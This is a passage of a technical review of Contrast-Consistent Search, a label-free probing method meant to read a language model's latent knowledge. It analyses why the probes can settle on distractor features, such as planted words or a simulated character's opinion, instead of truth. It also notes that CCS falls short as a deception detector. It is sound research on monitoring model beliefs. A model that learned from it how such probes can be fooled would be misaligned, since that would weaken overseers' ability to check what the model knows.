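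The equation also shows why prominence matters so much. The terms in **t** and **w** have the same form and satisfy negation-consistency equally well, and only the lengths of the two vectors distinguish them.

### Would a model bother?

Marks did not dispute the algebra. He objected to the suggestion that a language model computes exclusive-ors of features it has no apparent use for, which he called "absolutely bonkers". He had two general arguments against it.

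If models encoded the exclusive-or of two unrelated features as strongly as the features themselves, linear probes should hardly ever generalise to new datasets. Suppose someone trains an ordinary labelled probe for feature A on texts in which an unrelated feature B is always absent. On those texts, A and the exclusive-or of A and B are identical, so the probe will learn an equal mixture of the two. On texts in which B is always present, the exclusive-or is the opposite of A, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Almost any change of dataset alters some feature, so this failure should be common, but in practice linear probes often generalise, if imperfectly.

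The other argument is about capacity. If a model combined any two features this way, it could then combine the resulting features too, and a model with *N* features would end up with something like 2ᴺ.

Shah thought the idea was more natural than it looked. If a network has separate directions for A, for B and for their exclusive-or, later layers can read off any yes-no function of A and B with a linear operation. Training to predict text gives a model even more reason to compute the exclusive-or when a statement comes before a "Yes" or "No", because whether the answer is right depends on this kind of combination. He said that unpublished plots by the team supported him, though he couldn't remember whether they were of "Banana" and "Shed" or of another distractor. He didn't claim that the pattern would hold for all features in all models.

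Marks ran experiments to prove him wrong. He took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word *not*", which is true when exactly one of the two is true, has no obvious use. He trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest. In every case he examined, a probe picked out the exclusive-or with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

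One variation copied the conditions of CCS. Marks subtracted the average of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without "not". Linear probes could then no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but they could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice", as Shah's explanation required. Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

He then checked whether the result was an accident of large networks, which combine their inputs in so many ways that almost anything might be readable somewhere. He shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 75%, which a linear probe can reach by getting three of the four combinations right. So training had made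 the exclusive-or readable, though the reason is unclear.

The evidence has gaps. Marks tested only a handful of feature pairs, mainly on one model. A commenter tried something similar on an unnamed internal model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. They got above 90% on each feature separately but no more than 75% on the exclusive-or, and described the result as low-confidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence that a model represents one feature linearly doesn't establish that it represents another that way. Researchers therefore have to test each distractor on each model to find out whether CCS can learn it.

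### How exclusive-ors might get there

Marks found that probes generalise even though the exclusive-ors should stop them from doing so. The best explanation seems to be that the exclusive-ors are only weakly represented. In his plots, "not" lay along the direction of greatest variance and "Alice" along the third greatest, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Shah pointed out that a probe trained on labels can still generalise in this case. If feature A produces activations twice as large as those of the exclusive-or, A still outweighs the exclusive-or when it reverses, so the probe still answers correctly, with slightly less confidence.

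This is less reassuring for CCS. An ordinary probe works on activations that still contain the basic features, which can outweigh the combinations. CCS removes the answer word by normalisation, and its losses then reject any feature that is the same in both halves of a pair, so only combinations with the answer word are left. The distractor then competes only with the combination that represents truth, and either could be larger.

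Later work helps explain why exclusive-ors are present. Suppose a network encodes two features and also whether both are present. Counting each of the three as 0 or 1, the sum of the first two minus twice the third is the exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a toy network with 1,000 neurons to compute which of the 4,950 possible pairs of its 100 inputs had both inputs active. It learned a solution in which every neuron contributes to every output. Weighting the same neurons differently when reading the result could give any other function of two inputs, including the exclusive-or. A network trained for one purpose could therefore make exclusive-ors available even if they don't serve that purpose. However, the toy network did this only when few inputs were active at once, and it is much simpler than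 a language model.

The capacity argument has weakened somewhat as well. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a single layer can store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, in a form the next layer can easily read. The result assumes that only a few features are active on any one input. Exclusive-ors of two rarely active features are also rarely active, so they meet this condition. Exclusive-ors of arbitrarily many features don't, because as soon as one basic feature is active, exactly half of all possible combinations are active too. So there may well be room for the pairwise exclusive-ors that would have to be present for CCS to fail, but the theorem doesn't show that there is room for exclusive-ors of every combination of features, the possibility Marks found so implausible.

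Marks also concluded that CCS could be accurate on film reviews just by matching words. If a small model encodes combinations such as "contains *awesome*" with "contains *positive*", a probe could use them to judge quite well whether "the sentiment of this review is positive" is correct. Marks had never understood how the small models in the 2022 paper could follow its convoluted prompts, and this would explain it. Such a probe would be accurate on reviews without having found anything like the model's knowledge.

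### How general the obstacle is

Farquhar and colleagues briefly compare their theorems to a finding by Locatello and colleagues that one seemingly can't identify disentangled representations without supervision (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2019). A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each independent factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or size.

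The simplest illustration uses two independent quantities that both follow the standard bell curve. If you plot them as points on a plane, you get a round cloud. If you rotate the axes by any angle, the new coordinates are still independent and still follow the same curve, so you can't tell from the cloud which axes are the real ones. As in Theorem 2, some change to the solution gives a different answer that meets the criterion equally well.

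But the rotation argument is the stronger of the two, because it defeats every method that uses only the cloud of activations, whatever its objective. Theorem 2 covers only one loss, which ignores most of the information in the activations, including every relation between one question and another. A different objective might use that information. The comparison therefore supports dropping the claim that negation-consistency identifies knowledge, but it doesn't support abandoning consistency-based probing as a whole.

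Impossibility results of this sort also depend on what one assumes. If the data are a linear mixture of independent quantities that are not normally distributed, statisticians can recover the original axes without labels, apart from their order and scale. CCS makes a structural assumption too, by using only linear probes, but any distractor whose combination with the answer word has its own direction meets that assumption just as well as truth does.

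## How much work the consistency condition does

If countless features satisfy the CCS losses, something else may explain why the method was accurate in 2022. Contrast-pair PCA tests this by dropping the losses and keeping everything else. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, its average accuracy was only about one percentage point below that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that PCA was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS (the averages in the 2022 paper give 98.5%). This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not be very important.

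A ratio of accuracies makes the weaker method look closer to the stronger one than it is, because guessing already scores 50%. Measured from that baseline, PCA achieves about 95% of CCS's gain. The average also leaves out T0, the model on which the two methods differ most, with CCS about 12 points ahead. T0 was trained on most of the datasets, but that is a weaker reason to exclude it when comparing two probes on the same activations. Even so, CCS's lead over PCA on T0 is not strong evidence for the consistency loss, because the 2022 paper also tried a third method without that loss. This method looks for a direction along which the differences between the halves of the pairs form two clusters. It slightly beat CCS on T0, with 79.0%, and came within a point of it across all six models.

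The DeepMind team also found that, in Chinchilla, PCA and k-means were at least as accurate as CCS at most of the layers it tried. At the layer used for the main experiments, their results varied less between random starts than those of CCS.

### What contrast-pair PCA already rewards

Emmons's comparison does not show that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA on contrast pairs partly rewards it too. Take any direction in the activations, and let *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ be the scores of the "Yes" text and the "No" text along it. PCA looks for the direction in which the difference between the two scores varies most. Normalisation gives both scores an average of zero, so this variance is:

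$$\operatorname{Var}(s^{+}-s^{-}) = E[(s^{+})^{2}] + E[(s^{-})^{2}] - 2\,E[s^{+}s^{-}]$$

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, so their role is similar to that of the confidence loss. The last term raises the total when the two halves of a pair have scores of opposite sign and lowers it when the signs match, so it is a loose form of negation-consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit this breakdown to Nora Belrose and colleagues.

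PCA enforces consistency only loosely, because large scores can make up for inconsistent ones. Suppose one direction gives a pair the scores 2 and −1.8, and another gives it 10 and 6. The squared differences are 14.4 and 16, so PCA ranks the second direction higher, although it scores both halves well above zero. The CCS consistency loss is close to zero for the first direction and close to its maximum of one for the second. The two methods therefore favor different directions when some feature that both halves share varies a great deal.

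Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. If two methods are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. In every case the team examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than such a calculation predicts, which the team took as support for Emmons. This is weak evidence, though, because some questions are hard for any probe on a given set of activations, and that alone makes errors coincide. The team also argued that if two methods with such different motivations behave alike, results on current methods may predict how future ones behave. The formula above weakens that inference, because it shows that the motivations of CCS and PCA overlap more than the paper's description of PCA as ignoring consistency entirely would suggest.

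### Probes that nobody trained

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested how well a probe does with no training. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the models from the 2022 paper, and kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, random probes averaged 75%. Only a little of their advantage over chance comes from using the test set to choose which of the probe's two answers to call "true".

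A random direction overlaps slightly with every feature in the activations, so it can separate true from false only if truth accounts for a large share of the variation within the pairs. If truth lies along one direction and all other variation is spread evenly over the rest, the average accuracy of random probes is ½ + arctan(*r*)/π, where *r*² is the variance due to truth divided by the variance due to everything else. This reaches 75% when truth accounts for half of the total variance. Real activations don't fit this idealised case, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the variation truth would have to account for.

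One of the CCS paper's authors replied in the comments that the result was further evidence of that prominence. He noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair. Training improves accuracy, but on the easiest datasets much of the accuracy requires no search.

Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA it fell from 92% to 91% after the first round. He concluded there are at least 20 good candidates for the direction that holds the model's beliefs. Since combinations of them often work as well, he estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of information, far more than Burns had hoped.

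The author's stronger reply to this was that, for his purposes, 20 directions that sort the statements in the same way are one feature. For example, if every true statement has the value 1 in all coordinates and every false statement has −1, then each coordinate is a perfect probe, and all of them are at right angles. Another of Roger's experiments supports this reading. When he removed the one direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. Showing that the 20 probes were rival candidates would require finding questions on which they disagree, and Roger's post doesn't report such a comparison.

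His measurements of the loss on new questions are a bigger problem for consistency. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a CCS loss of 0.2. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on the test questions, even though they classified those questions accurately. They often classified both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Suppose a probe outputs 0.95 for the "Yes" text and 0.7 for the "No" text, and "Yes" is correct. Its loss on that pair is about 0.91, but its averaged prediction is 0.625, so it still gets the question right.

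The CCS author answered that he cared mainly about accuracy, and that because the method needs no labels, one could always put the hard questions into the training data. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way of sorting questions, but it gives up the explanation of why the method should find truth. A probe can memorise a small training set, so testing whether it has found a feature that behaves consistently requires new questions. On some datasets, the accurate probes had not found such a feature.

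### Accurate probes with unsure outputs

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, explain how accuracy can survive such inconsistency. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when the probe's output is higher for the "Yes" text than for the "No" text, which means:

$$\theta^{T}\left(\tilde{\phi}(x^{+}) - \tilde{\phi}(x^{-})\right) > 0$$

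The constant *b* and any requirement that the two probabilities add up to one have dropped out, and only the sign of the difference still matters.

Fry and colleagues' most striking example comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. A CCS probe on the last layer of UnifiedQA's decoder had outputs clustered around 0.5 but answered 97.8% of the questions correctly. A probe on the encoder was much more confident and scored 52.3%. They recommend that researchers stop reading the outputs as probabilities. This removes much of the original motivation for CCS, which was that a model's knowledge should obey the laws of probability.

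They also tried to work out what CCS is in effect optimising. For a weight vector of length one, let σ_d² be the average squared difference between the scores of a pair's two halves, and let σ_m² be the average square of their sum. The sum is zero when the scores are exact opposites, so a small σ_m² means that the direction is consistent. Fry and colleagues minimised:

$$L = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_{d}^{2} + \lambda\,\sigma_{m}^{2}$$

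With λ at 0, this only maximises the difference, as PCA does. With λ near 1, it mostly cancels the sum. The value of λ that best reproduced the directions CCS had found was at least 0.9 for every model and dataset they tried. So CCS does give consistency a lot of weight. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the PCA directions, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS. (This is compatible with frequent agreement between their answers, as the example of the many perfect coordinates shows.)

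Whether the extra weight helps depends on the activations. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five datasets.

| Activations | CCS | Contrast-pair PCA | Random probes | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
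| Average | 71.1 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

On UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS beat PCA by almost eight points, and when Fry and colleagues used labels to find the most accurate λ, it was between 0.71 and 0.89 on every dataset. On the encoder, PCA did better, and the best λ was 0 for three of the five datasets. The two methods nearly tie on average because sizeable gains and losses roughly cancel. Three models and five datasets are too few to predict which method will do better on a new model, and a method meant to work without labels can't rely on them to choose λ.

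### Removing one loss at a time

Schouten and Bloem examined the two losses separately, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They had run CCS on nine datasets, and they trained new probes with one loss removed on the five where it had worked well. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across random starts.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
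|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| Film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

The consistency loss, which expresses the method's idea about truth, performs badly by itself. Almost all of the method's performance comes from the loss that Burns and colleagues added to rule out a trivial solution. Consistency still raises accuracy on film reviews by six points, and on three of the datasets it largely removes the differences between random starts.

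The trivial solution, an output of 0.5 for every text, can arise when the weights have length zero or point in a direction in which the training activations do not vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented both by fixing the length of the weights at one and deleting the directions without variation. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone still stayed between 58% and 74%, which suggests that the confidence loss does more than prevent the trivial solution.

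A direction can come close to the trivial solution without reaching it. Along a direction in which the activations barely vary, every score is near zero and every output near 0.5. The two outputs for a pair then add up to almost exactly one, whatever the texts contain. For example, if both halves score 0.01, both outputs are 0.5025 and the consistency loss is 0.000025. The scores 2 and −1.8 give outputs of 0.88 and 0.14 and a loss of about 0.0005, 20 times as high. The consistency loss is therefore lower for a direction that carries almost no information than for one that separates the two halves clearly.

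The confidence loss penalizes scores near zero, so it rules out directions that produce them and pulls the probe towards high-variance directions. Probes trained on the consistency loss alone had almost no component in the high-variance directions. Where the contrast pairs make truth prominent, as they often do at the answer word, the confidence loss can lead the probe to truth even without a requirement that the two statements in a pair get opposite scores.

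This makes the 2022 accuracy poor evidence that consistency singles out truth, because the same accuracy would follow if truth merely happened to vary a lot in those pairs. But Schouten and Bloem removed losses only on datasets where CCS already worked, and only at the answer word, where prominence helps most.

Their results at the full stop after the answer favour consistency more. Contrast-pair PCA scored 56% on the comparisons, 51% on the cities and 53% on the Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. The differences contained the information, but not in their largest component. For the cities, the second component alone scored 97%. PCA had probably chosen a direction with high overall variance, like the one with scores of 10 and 6. These datasets are fairly direct evidence that the consistency condition can reject a more prominent direction that both halves share.

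### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem's repair is to ask for *relative* contrast consistency. The sum of a pair's two scores should be small compared with the scores themselves. One version subtracts the variance of the individual scores from the variance of the sums and looks for the direction in which the result is most negative. The squared terms cancel, so this amounts to choosing a direction of length one that maximises:

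$$-2\sum_{i} s_{i}^{+}s_{i}^{-}$$

This is the consistency term from the PCA formula, without the two terms that reward large scores of either sign. The next table applies the three criteria to the example scores.

| Scores of the pair | Consistency loss (lower is better) | Squared difference, as in PCA (higher is better) | −2*s*⁺*s*⁻ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1.8 | 0.0005 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
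| 10 and 6 | 0.995 | 16 | −120 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0 | −0.0002 |

Only the new criterion chooses the direction that separates the two halves.

To find the best direction, one stacks the normalised "Yes" activations as the rows of a matrix *X*⁺ and the "No" activations as the rows of *X*⁻, and solves:

$$-\left(X^{+T}X^{-} + X^{-T}X^{+}\right)\mathbf{w} = \mu\,\mathbf{w}$$

The solutions **w** are eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The eigenvalue μ is the amount of stretching, which here equals the value of the criterion along that direction, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the best direction overall. Standard linear algebra computes it directly from the data, without a starting point. CCS adjusts its weights step by step from a random start and may stop at a different local minimum each time. Solving the eigenproblem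 still doesn't determine which side means "true".

A second version minimizes the ratio of the variance of the sums to the variance of the scores. This ratio is 0 when the scores are exact opposites and 2 when they are identical. The table compares both versions with CCS, in per cent.

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest run | Contrast-pair PCA | Difference version | Ratio version |
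|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews, answer | 86, 87, 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

(RTE is a test of the same kind as SNLI, and COPA asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event.)

The eigenproblem matches CCS where CCS is reliable, and falls between the worst and best CCS runs where CCS varies. On SNLI, it falls below the median run. It therefore makes the answer reproducible but not more accurate. Reproducibility is still useful because the usual ways of reporting CCS can obscure its instability. Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss run of ten, while Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of theirs.

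### What the eigenvalues reveal

The eigenproblem also returns every other direction, ranked by how strongly each contrasts the two halves. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be well separated from the rest, as it is for the Amazon reviews. For SNLI, the eigenvalues decline gradually. Schouten and Bloem found this flatter pattern on the same datasets where CCS depended on its random start, so a researcher can use the eigenvalues as a warning without any labels.

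COPA shows what may lie behind the warning. Two of its eigenvalues stand out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it tracked how pleasant the answer was. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2, and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The two answers to a COPA question often differ in mood as well as in plausibility, and the model encoded the mood more strongly. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. A user without labels would have chosen the first direction, which was 53% accurate.

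The repair therefore explains a failure that had looked like bad luck with the optimiser, but it doesn't identify which direction is truth. In the simplified model of the "Banana" and "Shed" texts, combining the answer word with sentiment gives exactly opposite scores to the two halves, and so does combining it with the last word. If the directions for these two combinations are at right angles, the difference version returns the longer one. The ratio version gives both a perfect ratio of zero, so it can't distinguish them. Other repairs change the inputs instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), for example, alters the normalisation.

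Schouten and Bloem suggest that finding features other than truth can be an advantage because it makes the method more widely applicable. They applied a variant of the method to statements about cities, with and without the word "not", and recovered separate directions for whether the statement was true, whether it would be true without the negation, and whether it contained a negation. This is valuable for studying how a model organises information. But they identified the directions by comparing them with properties they already knew, which is impossible for claims that people cannot check.

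## Whether the search returns the most prominent feature

In COPA, a label-free search returned the mood of the answer because the dataset happened to contain that pattern. Farquhar and colleagues planted such patterns, or distractors, on purpose. They made two versions of each dataset, one with an ordinary prompt and one with a changed prompt, and trained the same kinds of probe on both. Where they planted a distractor, they scored the probes against both the correct answers and the distractor. A probe that has switched from truth to the distractor should score badly against the correct answers and well against the distractor.

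The experiments used three models, all from 2022 or earlier: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. The main results are for Chinchilla, using its activations at layer 30 of 80. Each method was used to train 50 probes from different random starts.

### Random words

The ordinary prompt contains a film review and ends with the answer, "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt adds "Banana" after the answer for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both prompts in a contrast pair get the same word.

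With the ordinary prompt, CCS, contrast-pair PCA and k-means all classified sentiment accurately. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the prompt, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the level of chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed". A substantial number of CCS runs identified the word perfectly and the others did not, although the runs differed only in their random initialization.

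A labelled probe still did well on the same activations, which suggests that they still contained the sentiment. But the paper scores that probe on its own training data, so it could have memorised the answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeats the experiment on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, with different random words and 30% of the reviews held out for testing. The labelled probe scored 94%, so the sentiment could be read from the activations, but the label-free methods, CCS and PCA, scored only 53% and 51%. The CCS probes followed the random word instead.

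Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that no real dataset looks like this. The comparison also has a flaw. Researchers read the activations at the last token, which is the answer in the ordinary prompt but the planted word in the modified one. Schouten and Bloem's results show that reading the activations at the full stop after the answer can be enough to make PCA fail, even with no distractor in the text. Some of the loss of accuracy on sentiment could therefore come from reading the activations too late. Adding the same word to every review would have separated this effect from the distractor's. However, the change of position can't explain why the probes detected "Banana".

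### What Alice thinks

The second experiment avoids this problem because the answer comes last in both versions. The modified text starts with a description of Alice as an expert on film reviews and states that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. A sentence after the review gives Alice's opinion, "positive" or "negative", which the team chose at random. The question "What do you think?" follows, and the text ends with "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

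On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. The methods failed in the same way at every other layer the team tried. A plot of the leading principal components showed the pairs in two large groups divided by Alice's opinion, each containing smaller groups divided by the review's sentiment.

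It is less clear what the probes had found. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, so a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the two words match. Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that this explanation fits their results equally well. The answer agrees with Alice in exactly the texts where the two words match, so no analysis of these activations can separate the two explanations. A better test would have had Alice say that she loved the film, or that she walked out of it.

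According to the introduction, everyone copies Alice, so a model trained to predict text should predict her word after "I think it is". The probes may instead have tracked this most likely continuation. That would still be a problem for CCS, because Burns wanted a method that did not depend on what a model would write next.

On any of these readings, the probes failed to find the sentiment, which is all premise 3 requires. The objections matter more for premise 4, because a probe that detects words isn't detecting anyone's belief.

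### What Alice would say

In the third experiment, the task is to choose which of two topics an encyclopedia entry from DBpedia is about. The prompt first shows Alice answering three examples. In the ordinary version, she gets all of them right. In the modified version, she answers correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". The prompt then gives the final passage without stating Alice's opinion about it, and ends by reporting that she says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2".

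Half of the final passages were about companies, and the rest were about thirteen other topics, such as animals and films. The team used only the passages on those thirteen topics to decide which of a probe's two outputs meant "true". Otherwise, they might have swapped the outputs of a probe that was wrong about companies and right about everything else, which would have hidden the effect.

Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly correct on both companies and the other topics. When Varma presented the work of Farquhar and colleagues in a 2024 talk, he mentioned the CCS result but not the PCA and k-means results.

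The simplified model of the activations suggests why the methods differed. Let *s* be +1 if Choice 1 is correct and −1 if Choice 2 is, and let *c* be −1 for companies and +1 for other topics. Alice picks Choice 1 when *sc* is +1. Suppose the activations contain a direction **t** for "this is the correct choice" and a direction **w** for "this is the choice Alice would make". After normalisation, the difference between the two halves of a pair is:

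$$\tilde{\phi}(x^{+}) - \tilde{\phi}(x^{-}) = 2s\,\mathbf{t} + 2sc\,\mathbf{w}$$

Both directions, **t** and **w**, give the two halves exactly opposite scores. If they are at right angles, PCA returns the longer one, even if the difference is tiny. CCS starts from a random point and can settle on either. If **t** were slightly longer than **w**, PCA would give the correct topic every time, while some CCS runs would find **t** and others **w**. The paper doesn't measure these lengths, but its plot of the activations shows four distinct clusters, as two such directions would produce.

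There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the text ends with a claim about what Alice says, and in the modified version Alice does give the wrong answer, so a probe that follows her could be classifying that claim correctly. Second, Alice isn't mistaken about companies. The prompt describes her as avoiding a word even when she would usually be expected to say it, so the probes that followed her tracked what she would say rather than what she believes. Neither point makes CCS a working deception detector, because a detector should mark a character's false answer as false even when the character was bound to give it.

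This experiment also comes closest to the silent failure that premise 3 describes. "Banana" and Alice's stated opinion have nothing to do with the truth, so a few easy questions would expose a probe that follows either of them. But the probes that followed the anti-capitalist Alice were accurate on thirteen of the fourteen topics, so a researcher who could check only albums, animals and films would have found nothing wrong.

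### Instructions to be literal

The fourth experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and has no planted distractor. Each prompt gives a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and ends with "True" or "False". One variation begins with instructions to interpret questions literally, research the answers carefully and avoid common myths. A second presents them as instructions given to a Professor Smith. Farquhar and colleagues took the wording from the original TruthfulQA paper to avoid suspicion that they had designed it to produce a particular result.

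Chinchilla's probes were less accurate with the plain prompt than with either instruction, and the difference was largest for PCA and k-means. Since the instruction without the professor also helped, the improvement didn't depend on introducing a character. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to irrelevant aspects of the prompt, and argue that such an instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge.

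Calling the instruction to take questions literally "irrelevant" seems too strong. If somebody asks what happens to people who break a mirror, "seven years of bad luck" correctly reports the superstition but is false as a claim about the world. The instruction makes clear that the question is about the world. It might also lead the model to compute the factual answer more clearly. If so, the probe would be finding knowledge that was harder to detect before.

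Farquhar and colleagues could tell that the literal prompt was better because they had the correct answers. Somebody using CCS on questions that nobody can answer would have to choose a prompt without that information, and the losses don't favour one wording over another. In their post, they therefore warn that the default prompt isn't safe. A user can't avoid the problem by choosing plain wording, because the plain default prompt was the worst of the three in this case.

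### How well the failures carry over

The results on the two T5 models are less uniform.

| Experiment | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Similar to Chinchilla on film reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracy; all label-free methods near chance on DBpedia | More resistant, though some CCS runs found the word |
| Stated opinion | Probes followed Alice after a single statement | Probes followed Alice after repeated statements; CCS runs split |
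| Implied opinion | Probes mostly detected whether the topic was a company, with either prompt | Accurate on all topics with either prompt |
| Literal instructions | Mostly near chance | Less systematic differences; k-means improved with the professor |

For T5-FLAN-XXL, which is instruction-tuned, the main comparison uses five statements of Alice's opinion because one had too little effect. When Farquhar and colleagues varied the number from none to seven, Chinchilla and T5-11B needed only one statement to show the pattern, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed more. The team suspects that instruction tuning made the model more robust. This matters because nearly all the models people use today have had such training, but the comparison includes only one instruction-tuned model, and it still failed with enough statements.

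The failure with random words is the best supported of the four, and it also appeared on Mistral-7B. The implied-opinion result is the weakest, because in the original paper it depends on one model and one method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports an attempt to reproduce it on three different models, in which CCS was highly accurate even with the anti-capitalist Alice.

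The results are strongest where the distractor is most artificial, and the experiment with the least artificial distractor is the one that others failed to reproduce.

### Patterns that nobody planted

Farquhar and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody will put random words into the texts they want to check. They answer that real data contain regularities that nobody has noticed, like the one in their "What" and "Why" example. They also suggest a deeper version of this problem, in which question writers misunderstand the subject and their wording reflects the misunderstanding. A probe might then track a distinction that comes from the writers' confusion.

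The team's appendix contains a modest example. When they trained CCS on T5-11B with the ordinary topic prompt, the probes were right about 60% of the time on topics other than companies and did much better on companies. The team concluded that the probes had mostly learned to recognise companies. A probe that could tell only whether a passage was about a company would answer correctly about every company. On other topics, it could rule out "Company" when that was the wrong option, about once in 13 times, and would have to guess otherwise, for an accuracy of about 54%. The team had made half the passages about companies in order to study Alice, which created a second distractor even in the version where Alice behaves normally. This and the pleasant and unpleasant answers in COPA are two cases in which a search found an unplanned pattern.

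Farquhar and colleagues tried directly to find a more worrying feature, using a dataset of statements that implied a political stance, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They list four possible explanations besides the hypothesis being wrong. They think it moderately likely that Chinchilla was too weak to notice the pattern, moderately likely that their code had a bug, and likely that the search found no robust direction at all. The fourth is that the probes behaved differently on the statements used to interpret them than on the training statements, which definitely happened and may have caused the whole result.

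Several of these could be true together, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models represent political groups' mistaken beliefs. It does count against a simple version of premise 3, in which any text written from a point of view would lead the search to that point of view. The team chose the text for that purpose, and the search still returned nothing recognisable.

Planted distractors also have the advantage of an even split, which natural ones often lack. The team put "Banana" after half the reviews and "Shed" after the other half. If a feature is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and a fraction *q* of the texts has it, its variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*). This is 1 for an even split and 0.36 if only a tenth of the texts have the feature. A rare pattern must therefore produce a much larger change in the activations to compete with truth, which is usually split evenly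 because researchers balance their datasets.

The experiments show that label-free probes can go wrong, and the unplanned cases show that this can happen without anyone deliberately causing it. These results don't provide an estimate of how often it happens on ordinary data. More realistic tests came later. For example, *Three Challenges and Two Hopes for Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes tests of a wider range of methods on datasets with several competing prominent features.

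### What "prominent" means

Farquhar and colleagues describe the most prominent feature as the one that the inductive biases favour. Taken literally, this makes their conclusion circular, because whatever a search returns is what its biases favoured. If every probe had found the sentiment of the reviews, sentiment would have been the most prominent feature by definition. The claim explains something only if researchers can tell which feature is most prominent without training the probe.

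*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers a definition that makes this possible. It calls a feature salient if the activations vary a lot along its direction. For contrast pairs, the relevant variation is in the differences between the two halves. To put a number on it, one can split the pairs by a known feature, such as the planted word, and measure how far apart the two groups lie compared with the total spread. Write Δ for the difference between the halves of a pair after normalisation. If each group contains half of the pairs, and *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average values of Δ in the two groups, then the feature's share of the variation is:

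$$P = \frac{\lVert M_1 - M_0 \rVert^{2}}{4\,E\lVert \Delta \rVert^{2}}$$

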